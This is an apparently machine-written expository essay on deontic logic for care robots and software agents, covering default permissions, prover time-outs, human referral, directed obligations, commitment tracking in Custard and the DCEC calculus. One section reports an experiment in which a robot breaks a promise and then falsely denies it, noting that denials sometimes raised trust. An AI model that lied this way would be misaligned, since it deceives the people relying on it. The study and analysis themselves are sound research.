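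People often leave gaps in rules without noticing. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, study a rule whose short form is that a care robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. They translate "A unless B" as ¬B → A, which implies nothing when B is true, because "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" leaves open that she might join remotely from Rome. Most listeners would take the short curtain rule to mean that the robot must leave the curtains closed if the user is undressed, but the translation leaves that case open, and permitting by default would let the robot open them. The full rule fills this gap by having the robot leave the curtains closed and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. The full rule still doesn't cover cases where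 nobody has asked.

The prohibitive rule can forbid a robot to do its duty if it counts only explicit permissions. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, which checks the actions of software agents against a policy. Each policy declares its own default, and the paper's examples all deny whatever is not explicitly permitted. One example permits an agent to install software, provided that it notifies the head of information security. The policy states this notification as a duty but does not explicitly permit it. The default would therefore block the required message unless another policy permits it or the engine treats duties as permissions.

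*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) avoids this by converting every obligation into a permission. Its version of the prohibitive rule has a different weakness. A permission covers every behaviour that entails the permitted one, and only an explicit prohibition can defeat it. If a robot is permitted to take the lift, it is also permitted to take the lift while humming, even though humming alone is forbidden by default. To make the default hold, an engineer would have to check each part of a combined action separately.

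### The 2006 test and the 2017 test

Two papers from the same laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute show how easily a design can switch from one default to the other. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues required a proof that an action is permissible before a robot performs it. The test for an action α is Γ ⊢ P α, where Γ is the set of norms and background facts, ⊢ means "proves", and P α means "α is permissible". An action that the norms don't mention has no such proof, so the test prohibits it by default. The researchers expected few such gaps because they assumed that a real hospital code would classify every basic action as permissible, obligatory or forbidden.

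*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) sets a test for actions that have both good and bad effects. The first condition is that the action is "not forbidden", meaning that there is no proof that it is forbidden. An action that the norms don't mention would pass, so this condition permits by default. But the action must also meet conditions on its benefits, the agent's intentions and the use of harm as a means.

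The printed formula for the first condition, F1, does not match this description:

Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))

Here a is the agent, t the time and σ the situation, and ⊬ means "does not prove". The part beginning with O means that the agent ought not to perform α, i.e. that α is forbidden. The negation sign before it changes this to "α is not forbidden". The formula therefore requires that Γ not prove that α is *not* forbidden, but the prose requires that Γ not prove that α *is* forbidden.

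The extra sign has large effects. If the norm base is consistent, the eight actions fare as follows:

| Actions | Permissive rule | Prohibitive rule | F1 as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three forbidden | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Two explicitly permitted | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Three unmentioned | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Number that pass | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Taken literally, F1 lets through everything the manager has forbidden and stops only the two actions the manager has allowed.

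The formula can be repaired in two ways, which lead to opposite defaults. Deleting the first negation sign gives Γ ⊬ O(…), the permissive test. Keeping the sign and changing ⊬ to ⊢ gives Γ ⊢ ¬O(…), which requires a proof that the action is not forbidden, as in 2006. The prose offers some support for the second repair because it also requires the action to rank as neutral or higher in an ethical hierarchy, which suggests that someone has classified the action. But the first repair is more likely the intended one. Later, the paper lists the information a system must supply for the test and has "Prohibitions" beside a formula with the same extra negation sign. The formula seems to have been read as a prohibition in both places.

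Their simulations of trolley problems would probably not have exposed the slip. The background axioms describe only one duty, which is to save two people on the track. If that duty implies neither a prohibition nor a permission for the tested actions, F1 gives the same result with or without the sign.

### When the prover runs out of time

A proof search can end with a proof, a countermodel showing that no proof exists, or a time-out. A time-out leaves the question open, so failing to find a prohibition does not prove that none exists. The logic of the 2017 paper is undecidable, so faster computers will not remove this problem.

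Suppose the robot allows five seconds for a proof that takes twelve. If the fire regulations in its norm base imply a ban on moving the chair, a robot with a permissive default finds no prohibition in time and moves the chair. If they instead imply a permission, a robot with a prohibitive default finds no permission in time and leaves the chair where it is. A slow prover can therefore lead the permissive robot to take forbidden actions and the prohibitive robot to refuse permitted ones. Adding norms can even lead the permissive robot to take forbidden actions it used to avoid, if the larger norm base slows the search so much that it no longer finds the prohibitions in time.

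Engineers can reduce the problem by choosing a decidable rule language, in which every search ends. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, which monitors software agents using policies written in one such language, Datalog. FORGE releases an action only if it can derive that the policy allows it and cannot derive that the policy denies it. It therefore blocks any action that the policy doesn't cover, as well as any that the policy both allows and denies.

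Some defeasible logics also treat "not provable" as a result. The prover SPINdle, which *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses, tags conclusions as provable or not provable. But Governatori and colleagues point out that circular norms can leave a conclusion with neither status. If the only relevant norm were "if you are obliged not to enter, you are obliged not to enter", their logic would neither prove the ban nor show that it is not provable, so the engineer would still need a default for that case.

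AgenticRei denies an action whenever its engine times out, crashes or finds no matching rule. Time-outs should be rare, since a complete check took less than 10 milliseconds in preliminary measurements. The verdict is the same in all three cases, but whoever writes the policy has to fix a missing rule, while an engineer has to fix a time-out. The system logs the response time and the matching rule for each decision, which should help them tell the cases apart.

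### When doing nothing breaks a duty

A prohibitive default can be unsafe when a robot causes harm by doing nothing. Suppose the care-home robot ought to deliver a dose at eight o'clock, and its norms forbid entering a room unannounced but do not mention entering after a knock. Under the prohibitive default, the robot may not enter even after knocking, so it stays outside and the dose is late.

Bringsjord and colleagues guarded against this in principle. They wanted robots to take only permissible actions and to perform all their obligatory ones, except where available actions tie or conflict. In their hospital example, delaying a patient's pain relief is a named action, *delay*, which one candidate ethical code requires and another forbids.

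Once waiting is named as an action, the prohibitive default applies to it too. If the robot can prove neither that it may enter nor that it may wait, the default forbids both, yet the robot will inevitably do one or the other. "When in doubt, do nothing" is therefore a norm about waiting that somebody has to justify for each situation. A norm base with a prohibitive default needs at least one explicitly permitted fallback, which may have to differ between an empty corridor and a resident's bedside.

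A physical robot may not be able to stop safely. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that unnecessary restriction can mean "a robot freezing mid-task", and that many physical tasks cannot safely pause unless the system preserves their state. For example, a robot that freezes while helping a resident out of bed could hurt the resident. The paper's monitor can respond to a problem during a task by letting the robot continue, pausing it, stopping it, returning it to an earlier state or handing control to a person.

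Some systems cannot detect omissions. Olson and colleagues use norms only to constrain plans that the agent has already chosen. If a user tells the agent that it *must* share her health conditions with her children, the agent gains a permission to share them but no intention to do so. It could never share them and still break no norm it checks. AgenticRei can detect some omissions because it registers a deadline for each duty that comes with a permission and raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline. For a medicine round, though, the alarm would have to come before the deadline.

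### Which default recent systems chose

Recent systems for software agents mostly prohibit by default. Joshi and colleagues want an agent's powers to grow only through a recorded change of policy. They worry about "authority creep", in which staff gradually relax the limits on an agent until it has powers that nobody decided to give it.

To protect privacy, Olson and colleagues chose the prohibitive rule for SocialBot, a dialogue agent that learns what people like and whom it may tell. If Plato has told SocialBot that he likes juice but has never said who may know, SocialBot answers Socrates with "Sorry I can't say." In a test on 1,536 synthetic dialogues with conflicting instructions, every answer was correct. The test covered only the sharing of preferences, so it shows that the system resolves conflicts as intended in that domain, but not whether a prohibitive default would suit an agent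 with a wider range of actions.

Work on robots and vehicles, by contrast, tends to permit by default. Following earlier research, *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) treats everything as permitted unless a norm makes an exception, such as its example norm that forbids robots to move into an office that another robot occupies. *An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning* (2019) lets a self-driving car tentatively assume that a speed is permitted if it has no information to the contrary, because the car has to act on incomplete information. The simulated arm of Waldner and colleagues is also permissive in effect, since its strictest planner discards only pushes that it predicts to be illegal.

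The difference probably depends less on attitudes to risk than on whether an engineer can list the possible actions. A software agent acts through separate, named calls, such as "install" or "export", so an engineer can choose which to permit. The robot arm's push is defined by four continuous numbers, so nobody can permit pushes one at a time. Qin and colleagues show how a robot's actions could become more like software calls. Their agent can act only through "capability packages", such as a robot skill or a motion routine. Each package includes a declaration of its risk, the permissions it needs and the environments it suits. A care home could then prohibit whole skills by default and leave the individual movements to the controller.

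### Mixed designs and referral to a human

Olson and colleagues suggest choosing the default by type of action, with the prohibitive rule for sensitive acts such as sharing personal information and the permissive rule for simple ones such as walking or sitting. For the care-home robot, humming and moving chairs could be permitted by default, and anything involving medicines or bedrooms prohibited. Some actions may fit none of the listed types, so the engineer still needs a default for those.

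Joshi and colleagues show how to keep such a classification up to date. They write norms about classes and let the engine infer each class's members. A ban on reading protected health information then covers genetic test results as soon as someone records them as a kind of health information. The care home's bedroom norms could cover a new treatment room in the same way, but only after someone had classified it.

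Another option is to report the gap in the policy and let the agent's settings determine what it does. In the policy language AOPL, an action is strongly compliant if the policy implies that it is permitted, and non-compliant if the policy implies that it is not permitted. *APIA* (2021), an architecture for agents that follow such policies, calls an action weakly compliant if the policy leaves unclear whether it is permitted. It offers a choice of modes, including a "paranoid" one, so the same policy can be used in robots that differ in how cautious they are. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2025) also distinguishes strong from weak compliance.

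A system that permits by default can still forbid actions when the facts are uncertain. Waldner and colleagues added a safety margin around the cube, so their planner rejected pushes that would bring the cube close to the forbidden cell. With a margin of 0.04 metres, the share of runs that obeyed the law rose from 64.7% to 88.7%. The robot also reached its goal more often, because in this set-up a violation could bar it from moving further.

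When automated methods give no verdict, Bringsjord and colleagues have the robot suspend its behaviour while human overseers investigate, using software to query theorem provers and model finders. The policy check of Qin and colleagues can return "allow", "modify", "deny" or "escalate", the last of which also sends the request to a person. But a system can refer a gap in its norms to a person only if it recognises the gap, and the formal guarantees of Qin and colleagues assume that the policies cover every registered capability, much as the 2006 paper assumed that the code classifies every action.

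The overseers' task depends on why there was no verdict. After a time-out, the norms may already contain the answer, and a technician who understands the prover can help find it. If there is a true gap in the norms, somebody has to create a new one, which takes the authority of the care home's manager rather than technical skill. The robot need not ask again if the manager's answer is added to the norm base.

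A suspended robot does not act, so referral alone does not get the medicine delivered. The request needs a time limit and a fallback in case nobody replies, and under a prohibitive default the norm base must also permit the robot to call for help. Many such questions can be settled early. The robot knows at seven o'clock that it ought to deliver a dose at eight, so it can use the hour before to check whether it may enter after knocking and to ask the manager.

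## Obligations owed to particular people, and the commitments that create them

A manager can fill a gap in a norm base by adding a norm, but has no authority to change some duties. Suppose the care-home robot has promised to bring a resident her glasses (g). An engineer could record this duty as O g, but the formula omits the person to whom the robot made the promise. From O g alone, a program cannot infer that the resident may release the robot from its promise, that a visitor may not, or that the resident should get the apology if the glasses never arrive.

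Jonker (2017), in *In Defense of Directed Duties*, gives the example of someone who promises to help Stephanie move house. Breaking this promise is wrong, and it also wrongs Stephanie in particular. A directed obligation is one that x (the bearer) owes to y (the counterparty), so that x wrongs y by breaking it. It is written O[x→y] A, where A is something that x does.

### Duties and claims

The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld argued in 1913 and 1917 that lawyers use the word "right" for four different relations. Each relation pairs one party's position with another's.

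| One party has | The other has | In the care home |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | A duty | The resident has a claim to her glasses, and the robot has a duty to bring them |
| A privilege | No claim | The robot may use the lift as far as the porter is concerned, and the porter has no claim that it stay out |
| A power | A liability | The resident can release the robot from its promise |
| An immunity | A disability | The nurse cannot release the robot from its promise to the resident |

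A claim and its duty are the same relation seen from two sides, so "the resident has a claim that the robot bring her glasses" is equivalent to O[robot→resident] g. According to Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, many Hohfeld scholars now call a privilege a liberty. A liberty resembles weak permission but holds only with respect to a particular person. In Hohfeld's example, the owner of a salad signs a contract with Y never to eat it. The owner loses the liberty to eat the salad with respect to Y but keeps it with respect to everyone else.

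Powers differ from permissions in what happens when someone lacks them. Markovich (2019), in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights*, reports David Makinson's observation that someone who acts without permission has to expect a sanction, while someone who acts without the necessary power does not succeed in the act. A nurse who tells the robot to forget about the glasses may break no rule, but the robot still owes them to the resident.

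Herrestad and Krogh (1995), in *Obligations Directed from Bearers to Counterparts*, introduced the directed obligation as an explicit operator. Earlier formulas for rights, in the tradition of the Swedish logician Stig Kanger, could express that a particular agent ought to act, but the agent might have owed the act to anyone. Herrestad and Krogh added one index for the bearer and another for the counterparty, and defined the directed obligation as a conjunction:

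O[x→y] A = O[x→ ] A ∧ O[ →y] A

The first half means that x has an obligation to do A, and the second means that someone owes it to y that x does A. They could have treated O[x→y] as basic, but they wanted a version without a counterparty for cases where it is unclear who the counterparty is, or whether there is one. A robot's duty to save electricity may be such a case.

The conjunction works only if every duty about the robot's actions falls on the robot. Suppose the robot owes it to a resident to remind him about his pill, and the manager owes it to the resident's daughter that the robot will remind him. Both parts of the conjunction are then true for the robot and the daughter, so by the definition the robot owes her the reminder, although only the manager does. Markovich's own logic avoids this by taking O[x→y] as basic.

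In Markovich's semantics, each ordered pair of agents has its own ideal worlds. O[robot→nurse] w is true if w holds in every world that is ideal with respect to the robot's duties to the nurse. The consistency axiom of standard deontic logic therefore applies to each pair separately. If the nurse wants the robot to wake a resident and the daughter wants it to let the resident sleep, O[robot→nurse] w and O[robot→daughter] ¬w are both true without contradiction.

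An engineer could easily lose this advantage by adding the plausible rule that the robot ought to do whatever it owes to somebody. The two directed obligations would then imply O w and O ¬w. Markovich acknowledges that her logic also keeps the usual problems of standard deontic logic within a single pair. The contradictions return if one person asks for incompatible things, or if the care-home norms about delivering and reporting are all duties to the same manager.

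### Who is the counterparty?

Suppose a daughter asks the robot to remind her father to take a pill at six, and the robot agrees. There are two well-known theories about whom it now owes the reminder.

Under the benefit theory, also called the interest theory and usually traced to Jeremy Bentham, the counterparty is the person whose interest the duty serves. This is the father, since the pill is for his health. Under the will theory, associated with Immanuel Kant and H. L. A. Hart, the counterparty is the person who controls the duty. This is the daughter if the care home lets only the person who requested a reminder cancel it.

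Each theory has trouble with this case. The daughter benefits too, because she worries less, and so does the pharmacy that sells the pills. A benefit theorist must therefore explain which interests count. The benefit theory also leaves open what the robot should do if the father says at five o'clock that he doesn't want a reminder, because having an interest in a duty is different from having the power to cancel it. The will theory settles that question, but if severe dementia leaves the father unable to exercise any control over the robot's duties, he has no claim to the reminder, even though his health depends on it. Markovich notes that several civil-law countries have separate terms for the ability to have rights and the ability to change them, and that children have only the first.

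Makinson suggested a more practical test, based on what legal theorists call the claimant theory. By this test, x owes A to y if and only if y has the power to start legal action against x if x fails to do A. The test fails if this condition is written with the ordinary arrow of material implication. When the robot does remind the father, "if it fails, y can take action" is true for every y because the "if" part is false, so the robot would have owed the reminder to everyone, including the postman. The logician Marek Sergot also objected that anyone can start a legal action, although most would lose.

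Markovich replaces the power to sue with a claim to a remedy, and puts the conditional inside a necessity operator:

O[x→y] A ↔ □(x fails to do A → y has a claim that the judiciary make x compensate for A)

The necessity requirement rules out the postman, because in some possible cases the robot fails and he has no claim. Since the formula doesn't require the power to sue, it also covers people who have rights but cannot go to court themselves. The formula does not reduce claims to anything simpler, because the claim against the judiciary is itself a claim to which the formula applies. This fits Hohfeld's view that nothing more basic defines these relations.

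In a care home, the manager could take the place of the judiciary. The robot would then owe the reminder to whoever has a claim on the manager if the robot fails to give it. If both the father and the daughter can use the complaints procedure, the robot owes the reminder to both.

The choice between the claimant and benefit theories determines who can release a robot from an obligation, although Markovich considers the distinction artificial and observes that their supporters ended up with the same formal representation of rights. It seems safest to record two obligations, O[robot→father] and O[robot→daughter], and let each person cancel only the one owed to them. If the father alone declines the reminder, the robot still owes it to the daughter and would have to remind him anyway. The engineer could avoid this by making the promise to her conditional, so that the robot reminds him unless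 he has declined.

Permissions are harder to direct toward a particular party than obligations are. *Contracts for Interacting Two-Party Systems* (2012) reports that directed permissions lacked a clear counterparty, which caused difficulties under both the claimant theory and the benefit theory. It finds the concept clearer for actions that two parties can only perform together, such as handing over a pair of glasses, which someone has to take.

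### Social commitments

Logics of directed obligation describe who owes what to whom at a given moment, but a robot also needs to track how these relations begin, change and end. In the 1990s, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguished a social commitment, which one agent makes to another, from an agent's private commitment to its own plans. The computer scientist Munindar Singh developed social commitments into a tool for designing systems of interacting software agents. The usual notation is

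C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome)

which means that the debtor is committed to the creditor to bring about the outcome if the condition holds. The debtor is the bearer of a directed obligation, and the creditor is its counterparty. For the reminder, this gives C(robot, daughter, father has not declined, robot reminds father).

A commitment can go through the following steps:

| Step | What happens |
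|---|---|
| Create | The debtor makes the commitment, for example by promising |
| Detach | The condition comes true, so the debtor now owes the outcome unconditionally |
| Discharge | The outcome comes about |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws |
| Release | The creditor lets the debtor off |
| Delegate | Another agent takes over as debtor |
| Assign | Another agent takes over as creditor |
| Violate | The condition has come true, but the outcome can no longer come about in time |

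Detaching a commitment is a case of factual detachment. Unlike a formula such as O(q | p), each commitment is a separate entry with its own history. If the robot promises to bring the same resident her glasses on two mornings, breaking the first promise does not affect the second.

Canceling and releasing both end the commitment, but they need separate treatment because different parties perform them. If a robot could cancel its promises without consequence, nobody could rely on them. A designer can forbid canceling, or allow it only if the robot takes on a new commitment to make up for it. The designer also has to decide who is responsible when the robot delegates a task. If the robot passes an errand to a porter who forgets it, the resident needs to know whether to complain about the porter or the robot.

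### The promised glasses

At 10:00, the robot tells a resident that it will bring her glasses by noon if she tells it within the hour where she left them. This creates the commitment C(robot, resident, she tells it where they are, she has them by noon). At 10:20 she says they are in the day room, which detaches the commitment. At 11:30, before the robot has fetched the glasses, a nurse orders it to take a wheelchair to another building, a trip that will last until 12:30.

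Under the care home's norms, only the resident can release the robot from its promise. The nurse's order therefore creates a second duty and leaves the first in place. The robot now owes the glasses to the resident and the trip to the nurse, and it cannot do both in time.

The robot's best option is to contact the resident at once. If she says that after lunch is fine, she releases it from the original commitment, and it can make a new one with a later deadline. If she is asleep, her silence does not count as a release. The robot could also try to delegate the errand to the porter, if the norms let it do so without her consent. If he delivers the glasses by noon, she has what the robot promised her.

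If none of this works, the robot has to choose, and the record of commitments gives it no basis for choosing. The norm base therefore needs a ranking, such as one that places orders about urgent care above errands. If the wheelchair is for a resident who has fallen, the robot should put that order first. At noon it violates its commitment to the resident waiting for her glasses, and it owes her an explanation and the glasses as soon as possible. This contrary-to-duty obligation is owed to her, so an apology to the nurse would not fulfil it.

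A program that stored only the robot's current task would probably have replaced the glasses task with the wheelchair task at 11:30. After the trip, it would have had no record that anyone was still waiting.

Logics of rights are also weak at choosing between duties. Dong, Markovich and colleagues explain in a chapter of *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* that these logics mostly use very weak rules for action, which limits their use for planning. Research on planning mostly ignores rights. Dong and colleagues try to combine the two, using cases such as a patient who needs his test results to choose a treatment and has a right to know them.

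### Computing the stages from recorded events

Custard is a language for specifying commitments and other norms so that a database can work out what stage each has reached. Chopra and Singh's example in *Custard* is a company that stores patients' health data. The company commits to each patient that it will authorize a third party, such as a health coach, within a day of the patient granting that party access.

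The robot's promise could be written in Custard as follows, with times in minutes:

```
commitment GlassesCom robotID to residentID
create Promised
detach Located[0, Promised + 60]
discharge Delivered[0, Promised + 120]
       or Released[0, Promised + 120]
```

Promised, Located, Delivered and Released are tables of recorded events. Each row has a timestamp and includes the number of the promise and the resident's identifier, which the program uses to match events with one another. The brackets give the period in which an event has to occur. From this specification, Custard derives one query for each stage:

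| Stage | What the query looks for | Result if the robot goes with the wheelchair |
|---|---|---|
| Created | A promise | 10:00 |
| Detached | A promise, and an answer from the resident within the hour | 10:20 |
| Expired | A promise, but no answer within the hour | No result |
| Discharged | A promise, and a delivery or release before noon | No result |
| Violated | A promise and an answer, but no delivery or release before noon | 12:00 |

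The discharge query does not require the resident's answer. If she had never replied and the robot had found the glasses on its own at 11:30, the commitment would have been both expired and discharged, which Chopra and Singh allow.

The query for violations returns nothing at 11:50, even if the robot is already in the other building, because the glasses could still arrive. Chopra and Singh prove that once a query has returned an event, it will keep returning it as the database grows. They call this property stability. If the robot delivers the glasses at 12:20, the violation therefore stays on record. Custard also lets one norm refer to another, so an engineer can write the contrary-to-duty obligation to apologise directly:

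```
commitment RepairCom robotID to residentID
create violated GlassesCom
discharge Apologised[0, violated GlassesCom + 30]
```

The nurse's order cannot release the robot from its promise to the resident as long as the Released table stores the identifier of the person who spoke. The query ignores a row with the nurse's identifier because it does not match the promise. If the software instead entered the resident's identifier whenever anyone told the robot to drop the errand, anyone could release the robot.

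Custard has no built-in stage for release. In the health-data example, Chopra and Singh let patients change their minds by writing the condition as "Allowed except Revoked". Custard treats an event as not having occurred only once the period in which it could occur has ended. The clause sets no deadline for revoking access, so that period never ends. Taken literally, the condition would therefore never count as met, and no query could find that the company had broken its commitment. The glasses specification avoids this by listing release, with a deadline, as one way to discharge the commitment. The Released table still distinguishes promises the robot kept from those residents waived.

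The compiler translates these specifications into SQL, the standard language for database queries. This saves a lot of work, since one of Chopra and Singh's specifications takes four lines, while the query for just one of its stages runs to dozens of lines, with several layers of nested queries. Custard can also count events. In one example, the company must declare a third party "out of compliance" if it illegitimately forwards a patient's data more than twice in a year. A care home could similarly have the robot alert the manager after its third broken promise in a month.

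Custard leaves each agent to decide whether to keep or break a norm. At 11:30 it can show that the robot owes the resident her glasses, but not whether the robot should deal with the wheelchair first.

### A place for the counterparty in DCEC

The deontic cognitive event calculus, or DCEC, is the Rensselaer logic in which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote their test for actions with both good and bad effects. Its obligation operator, O(a, t, φ, ψ), has places for the bearer, time, circumstance and content of the obligation, but none for the party to whom it is owed.

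Mentioning the resident in the content, as in "the robot gives the glasses to the resident", does not solve the problem, because the robot may owe the action to someone other than the person it affects. The notation in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) has the same limitation. It expresses "a buyer must pay a seller" as must((buyer, pay, seller)), where the third place is for the role or object on which the buyer acts. The seller here is also the creditor, but must((robot, remind, father)) would be the right formula whether the robot owed the reminder to the father or to his daughter.

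The most direct change to DCEC would be a fifth place, giving O(a, b, t, φ, ψ) with b as the counterparty. A prover would still treat b as an idle label until someone added axioms that use it. Alternatively, an engineer could keep the operator and give each commitment a name, c. The event calculus, the part of DCEC that describes which events start or end which facts, could then represent its history. This encoding needs at least the following:

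1. Facts that identify the parties: debtor(c, robot) and creditor(c, resident).
2. A rule that making the promise and meeting its condition start the fact active(c).
3. Rules that delivery, or a release by the creditor of c, ends active(c).
4. An obligation whose circumstance is active(c) and whose content is that the robot delivers the glasses before noon.
5. A rule that if noon passes while c is active, the robot ought to apologise to the creditor of c.

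The engineer must also ensure that the prover can infer that nothing else ends active(c). Otherwise, the prover could not show that the duty still held after the nurse's order.

The second encoding requires no change to the logic but loses the main benefit of directed obligations. The promise and the nurse's order both produce ordinary obligations for the robot, so they can conflict just as two norms in standard deontic logic can. With a fifth place, the engineer could require consistency only among duties to the same person.

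### How people treat a robot's promises

In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people each played a competitive tablet game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Players scored points by shooting asteroids in ten one-minute rounds. Occasionally, one of the two players received a bonus and could either destroy every asteroid on the screen or immobilize the opponent for 15 seconds. Participants earned about 90 points on average for destroying the asteroids and 58 for immobilizing Echo, so those who immobilized the robot usually gave up points.

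Before the third round, Echo said, "I promise I won't immobilize you." During the round it did so anyway. With half the participants it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, and with the other half it celebrated. After the round, it either apologised or denied having done it. Participants received their first bonus in the next round. The following shares used it to immobilize Echo:

| Echo's reaction | Then apologised | Then denied it |
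|---|---|---|
| "I hit the wrong button!" | 14.3% of 21 people | 28.6% of 21 people |
| Celebrated | 30% of 20 people | 60% of 20 people |

Many of those who immobilized Echo at this point later gave retaliation as a reason. The difference between the celebrating robot and the clumsy one disappeared when participants received their second and third bonuses. Participants' average agreement with "Echo lied to me" was 5.56 out of 7. Those who heard Echo celebrate and then apologise agreed most strongly, at 6.50, perhaps because Echo admitted in that apology to breaking a promise.

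Of the 20 participants who said afterwards that they had promised in return not to immobilize Echo, 90% never immobilized it, compared with 51.6% of the other 62. They kept to this even though Echo had broken its own promise and they might have felt released from theirs. They also trusted Echo more than the other participants did.

This evidence that promises to robots bind people is weaker than it looks. Participants chose whether to promise, and Sebo and colleagues suggest that those who did may already have been more trusting. Participants also reported their promises only after the game, when those who had never attacked Echo may have been more willing to say they had promised not to. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the retaliation was due to Echo's broken promise, because there was no group in which Echo attacked without having promised anything.

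People can feel committed to a robot even without a promise. In *The perception of a robot partner's effort elicits a sense of commitment*, Szekely, Powell and colleagues (2019) had people play a version of the game Snake that became more boring as each round went on. The players believed their partner was a humanoid robot connected over the internet, and they could end a round whenever they liked. They kept going longer when the robot seemed to be making an effort. A record of explicit promises would not include this sense of commitment.

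Apologies can also create new commitments. When Echo apologised, it added, "It won't happen again." In *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues studied such apologies in an online experiment on repeated failures, in which the robot's words did not match its gestures. Some apologies came with a warning and others with a promise. If the care-home robot apologises for the glasses and promises to be on time tomorrow, its software should record the promise as another commitment, with the resident as creditor.

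The game also shows why designers should not choose an apology only for its effect on trust. Among participants whose robot had celebrated, those who heard a false denial gave the robot slightly higher trust ratings than those who heard an apology, although the difference was not statistically significant. Sebo and colleagues caution against repairing trust through deception, and cite earlier research on people in which a denial backfired once others discovered it was a lie. A robot's lie would be easy to discover if its commitments were on record.

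### Can a robot owe anything?

Some may object to listing a robot as a debtor. A person who owes something can understand the debt, feel guilty about breaking a promise and pay compensation. The care-home robot has no money, and taking away its battery would not punish it. On this view, "the robot owes the resident her glasses" is at best a figure of speech, and at worst a way for the care home to blame a machine for its own failures.

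The best reply grants that the robot itself may owe nothing. Chopra and Singh define an agent as software that acts on behalf of a principal, either a human or an organization. The robot's promise can therefore commit the care home, much as a shop assistant's promise can commit the shop. The record fixes what the resident may expect and by when. It also gives her grounds to demand an account, since in their scheme whoever bears a commitment must answer for it to the other party.

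This reply works only if the record includes a human or organization that has to answer for the robot. The DCEC encoding would need an added fact such as answerable(c, manager). Markovich's formula also needs an adjustment, because in it the judiciary makes the debtor compensate for the failure. If the debtor is a robot, whoever answers for it has to provide any compensation that the robot cannot.

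A different argument starts from cooperation. *(How) Can robots make commitments?* (2014) takes what its subtitle calls a pragmatic approach. In *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues start from a philosophical tradition which holds that people can act together successfully only if they can commit to shared goals and plans. This suggests that robots need similar abilities to carry out joint tasks with people. The argument supports building robots that track commitments, but it does not show that robots can be blamed for breaking them.

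*Can a robot lie?* reports that people blame an artificial agent for lying as much as they blame a human. If the same is true of broken promises, residents may complain to the robot, and the manager, who could change its schedule, may never hear about the problem. The robot's apology should therefore tell the resident whom she can complain to.

If the robot's promises commit the care home, the manager also has to decide which promises the robot may make. In Hohfeld's terms, the robot needs a power to create duties for the home. The manager might grant it this power for errands and reminders, but not for changes to a resident's medicine. The home cannot expect residents to know these limits, so the robot should refuse to promise anything outside them.

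## Calculi that combine obligation with knowledge, belief, intention and events

A robot can act only on what it believes. Suppose the manager tells the care-home robot to help anyone it believes to be injured. The formal condition has to mention the robot's belief. If the norm were written as "for every resident x, if x is injured, the robot ought to help x", the robot would break it whenever someone was injured behind a closed door without the robot knowing. The condition also has to mention a time, so that a belief from last week doesn't oblige the robot to help a resident who has since recovered. Other duties depend on other people's beliefs. For example, the robot need not report a missed dose to a nurse who already knows about it.

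Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, say that a logic for ethical principles of this kind needs separate operators for belief, intention and obligation, each with a time attached, quantifiers such as "for every", and a way to express beliefs about oneself. If a robot sees on a security screen that a robot is blocking the fire exit, it may not realise that it is looking at itself, and it has no reason to move until it does. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, say that moral reasoning requires at least first-order modal logic, which adds modal operators to first-order logic.

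### Why knowledge is not an ordinary predicate

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a short proof to show the problem with staying within first-order logic and treating "knows" as a predicate, like "is taller than". In their example, Moe owns a knife, and an agent a knows that the knife's owner is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer.

1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))) (premise)
2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)) (premise)
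3. Moe = owner(knife) (premise)
4. K(a, Killer(Moe)) (from 1 and 3)

Line 4 contradicts line 2, although the premises describe an ordinary gap in someone's knowledge. First-order logic lets us exchange two names for the same thing anywhere in a formula, but doing so after "a knows that" is a mistake. In a care home, for example, a robot may know that the resident of room 12 is allergic to penicillin without knowing that the woman in the corridor is that resident. If "knows" were a predicate, these facts would be contradictory.

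*the deontic cognitive event calculus dcec*, a web page by Rensselaer's RAIR Lab, raises the same objection to storing beliefs as facts that change over time, and adds that more complex first-order encodings all seem to fail. DCEC therefore makes knowledge a modal operator and does not allow the exchange inside it. Logicians call such operators "intensional", with an s, whether or not they involve intentions.

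### The language of DCEC

DCEC divides the things it can name into sorts, which are like types in a programming language. The main sorts are agents, moments, events, fluents, action types and actions. A fluent is a fact that can change over time, such as "the resident has had her 8 o'clock dose", which we can call *given*. Delivering is an action type, and the robot's delivering is an action, which is a kind of event.

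The first-order core is the event calculus. Vacura (2020), in *Modeling artificial agents' actions in context*, explains its vocabulary in plain language. For the care home, the main formulas would be:

- happens(action(robot, deliver), 8): the robot delivers at eight.
- initiates(action(robot, deliver), given, 8): delivering at eight makes *given* true.
- terminates(e, f, t): event e makes fluent f false at time t.
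- clipped(8, given, 9): something makes *given* false between eight and nine.
- holds(given, 9): *given* is true at nine.

If the robot delivers at eight and nothing clips *given* (makes it false) before nine, then *given* holds at nine. Vacura takes "initiates" to imply that the event happened. A robot comparing possible actions needs a weaker reading, in which the event would have its effect if it happened.

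The modal operators go on top of this core:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P(a, t, φ) | Agent a perceives at time t that φ |
| K(a, t, φ) | a knows at t that φ |
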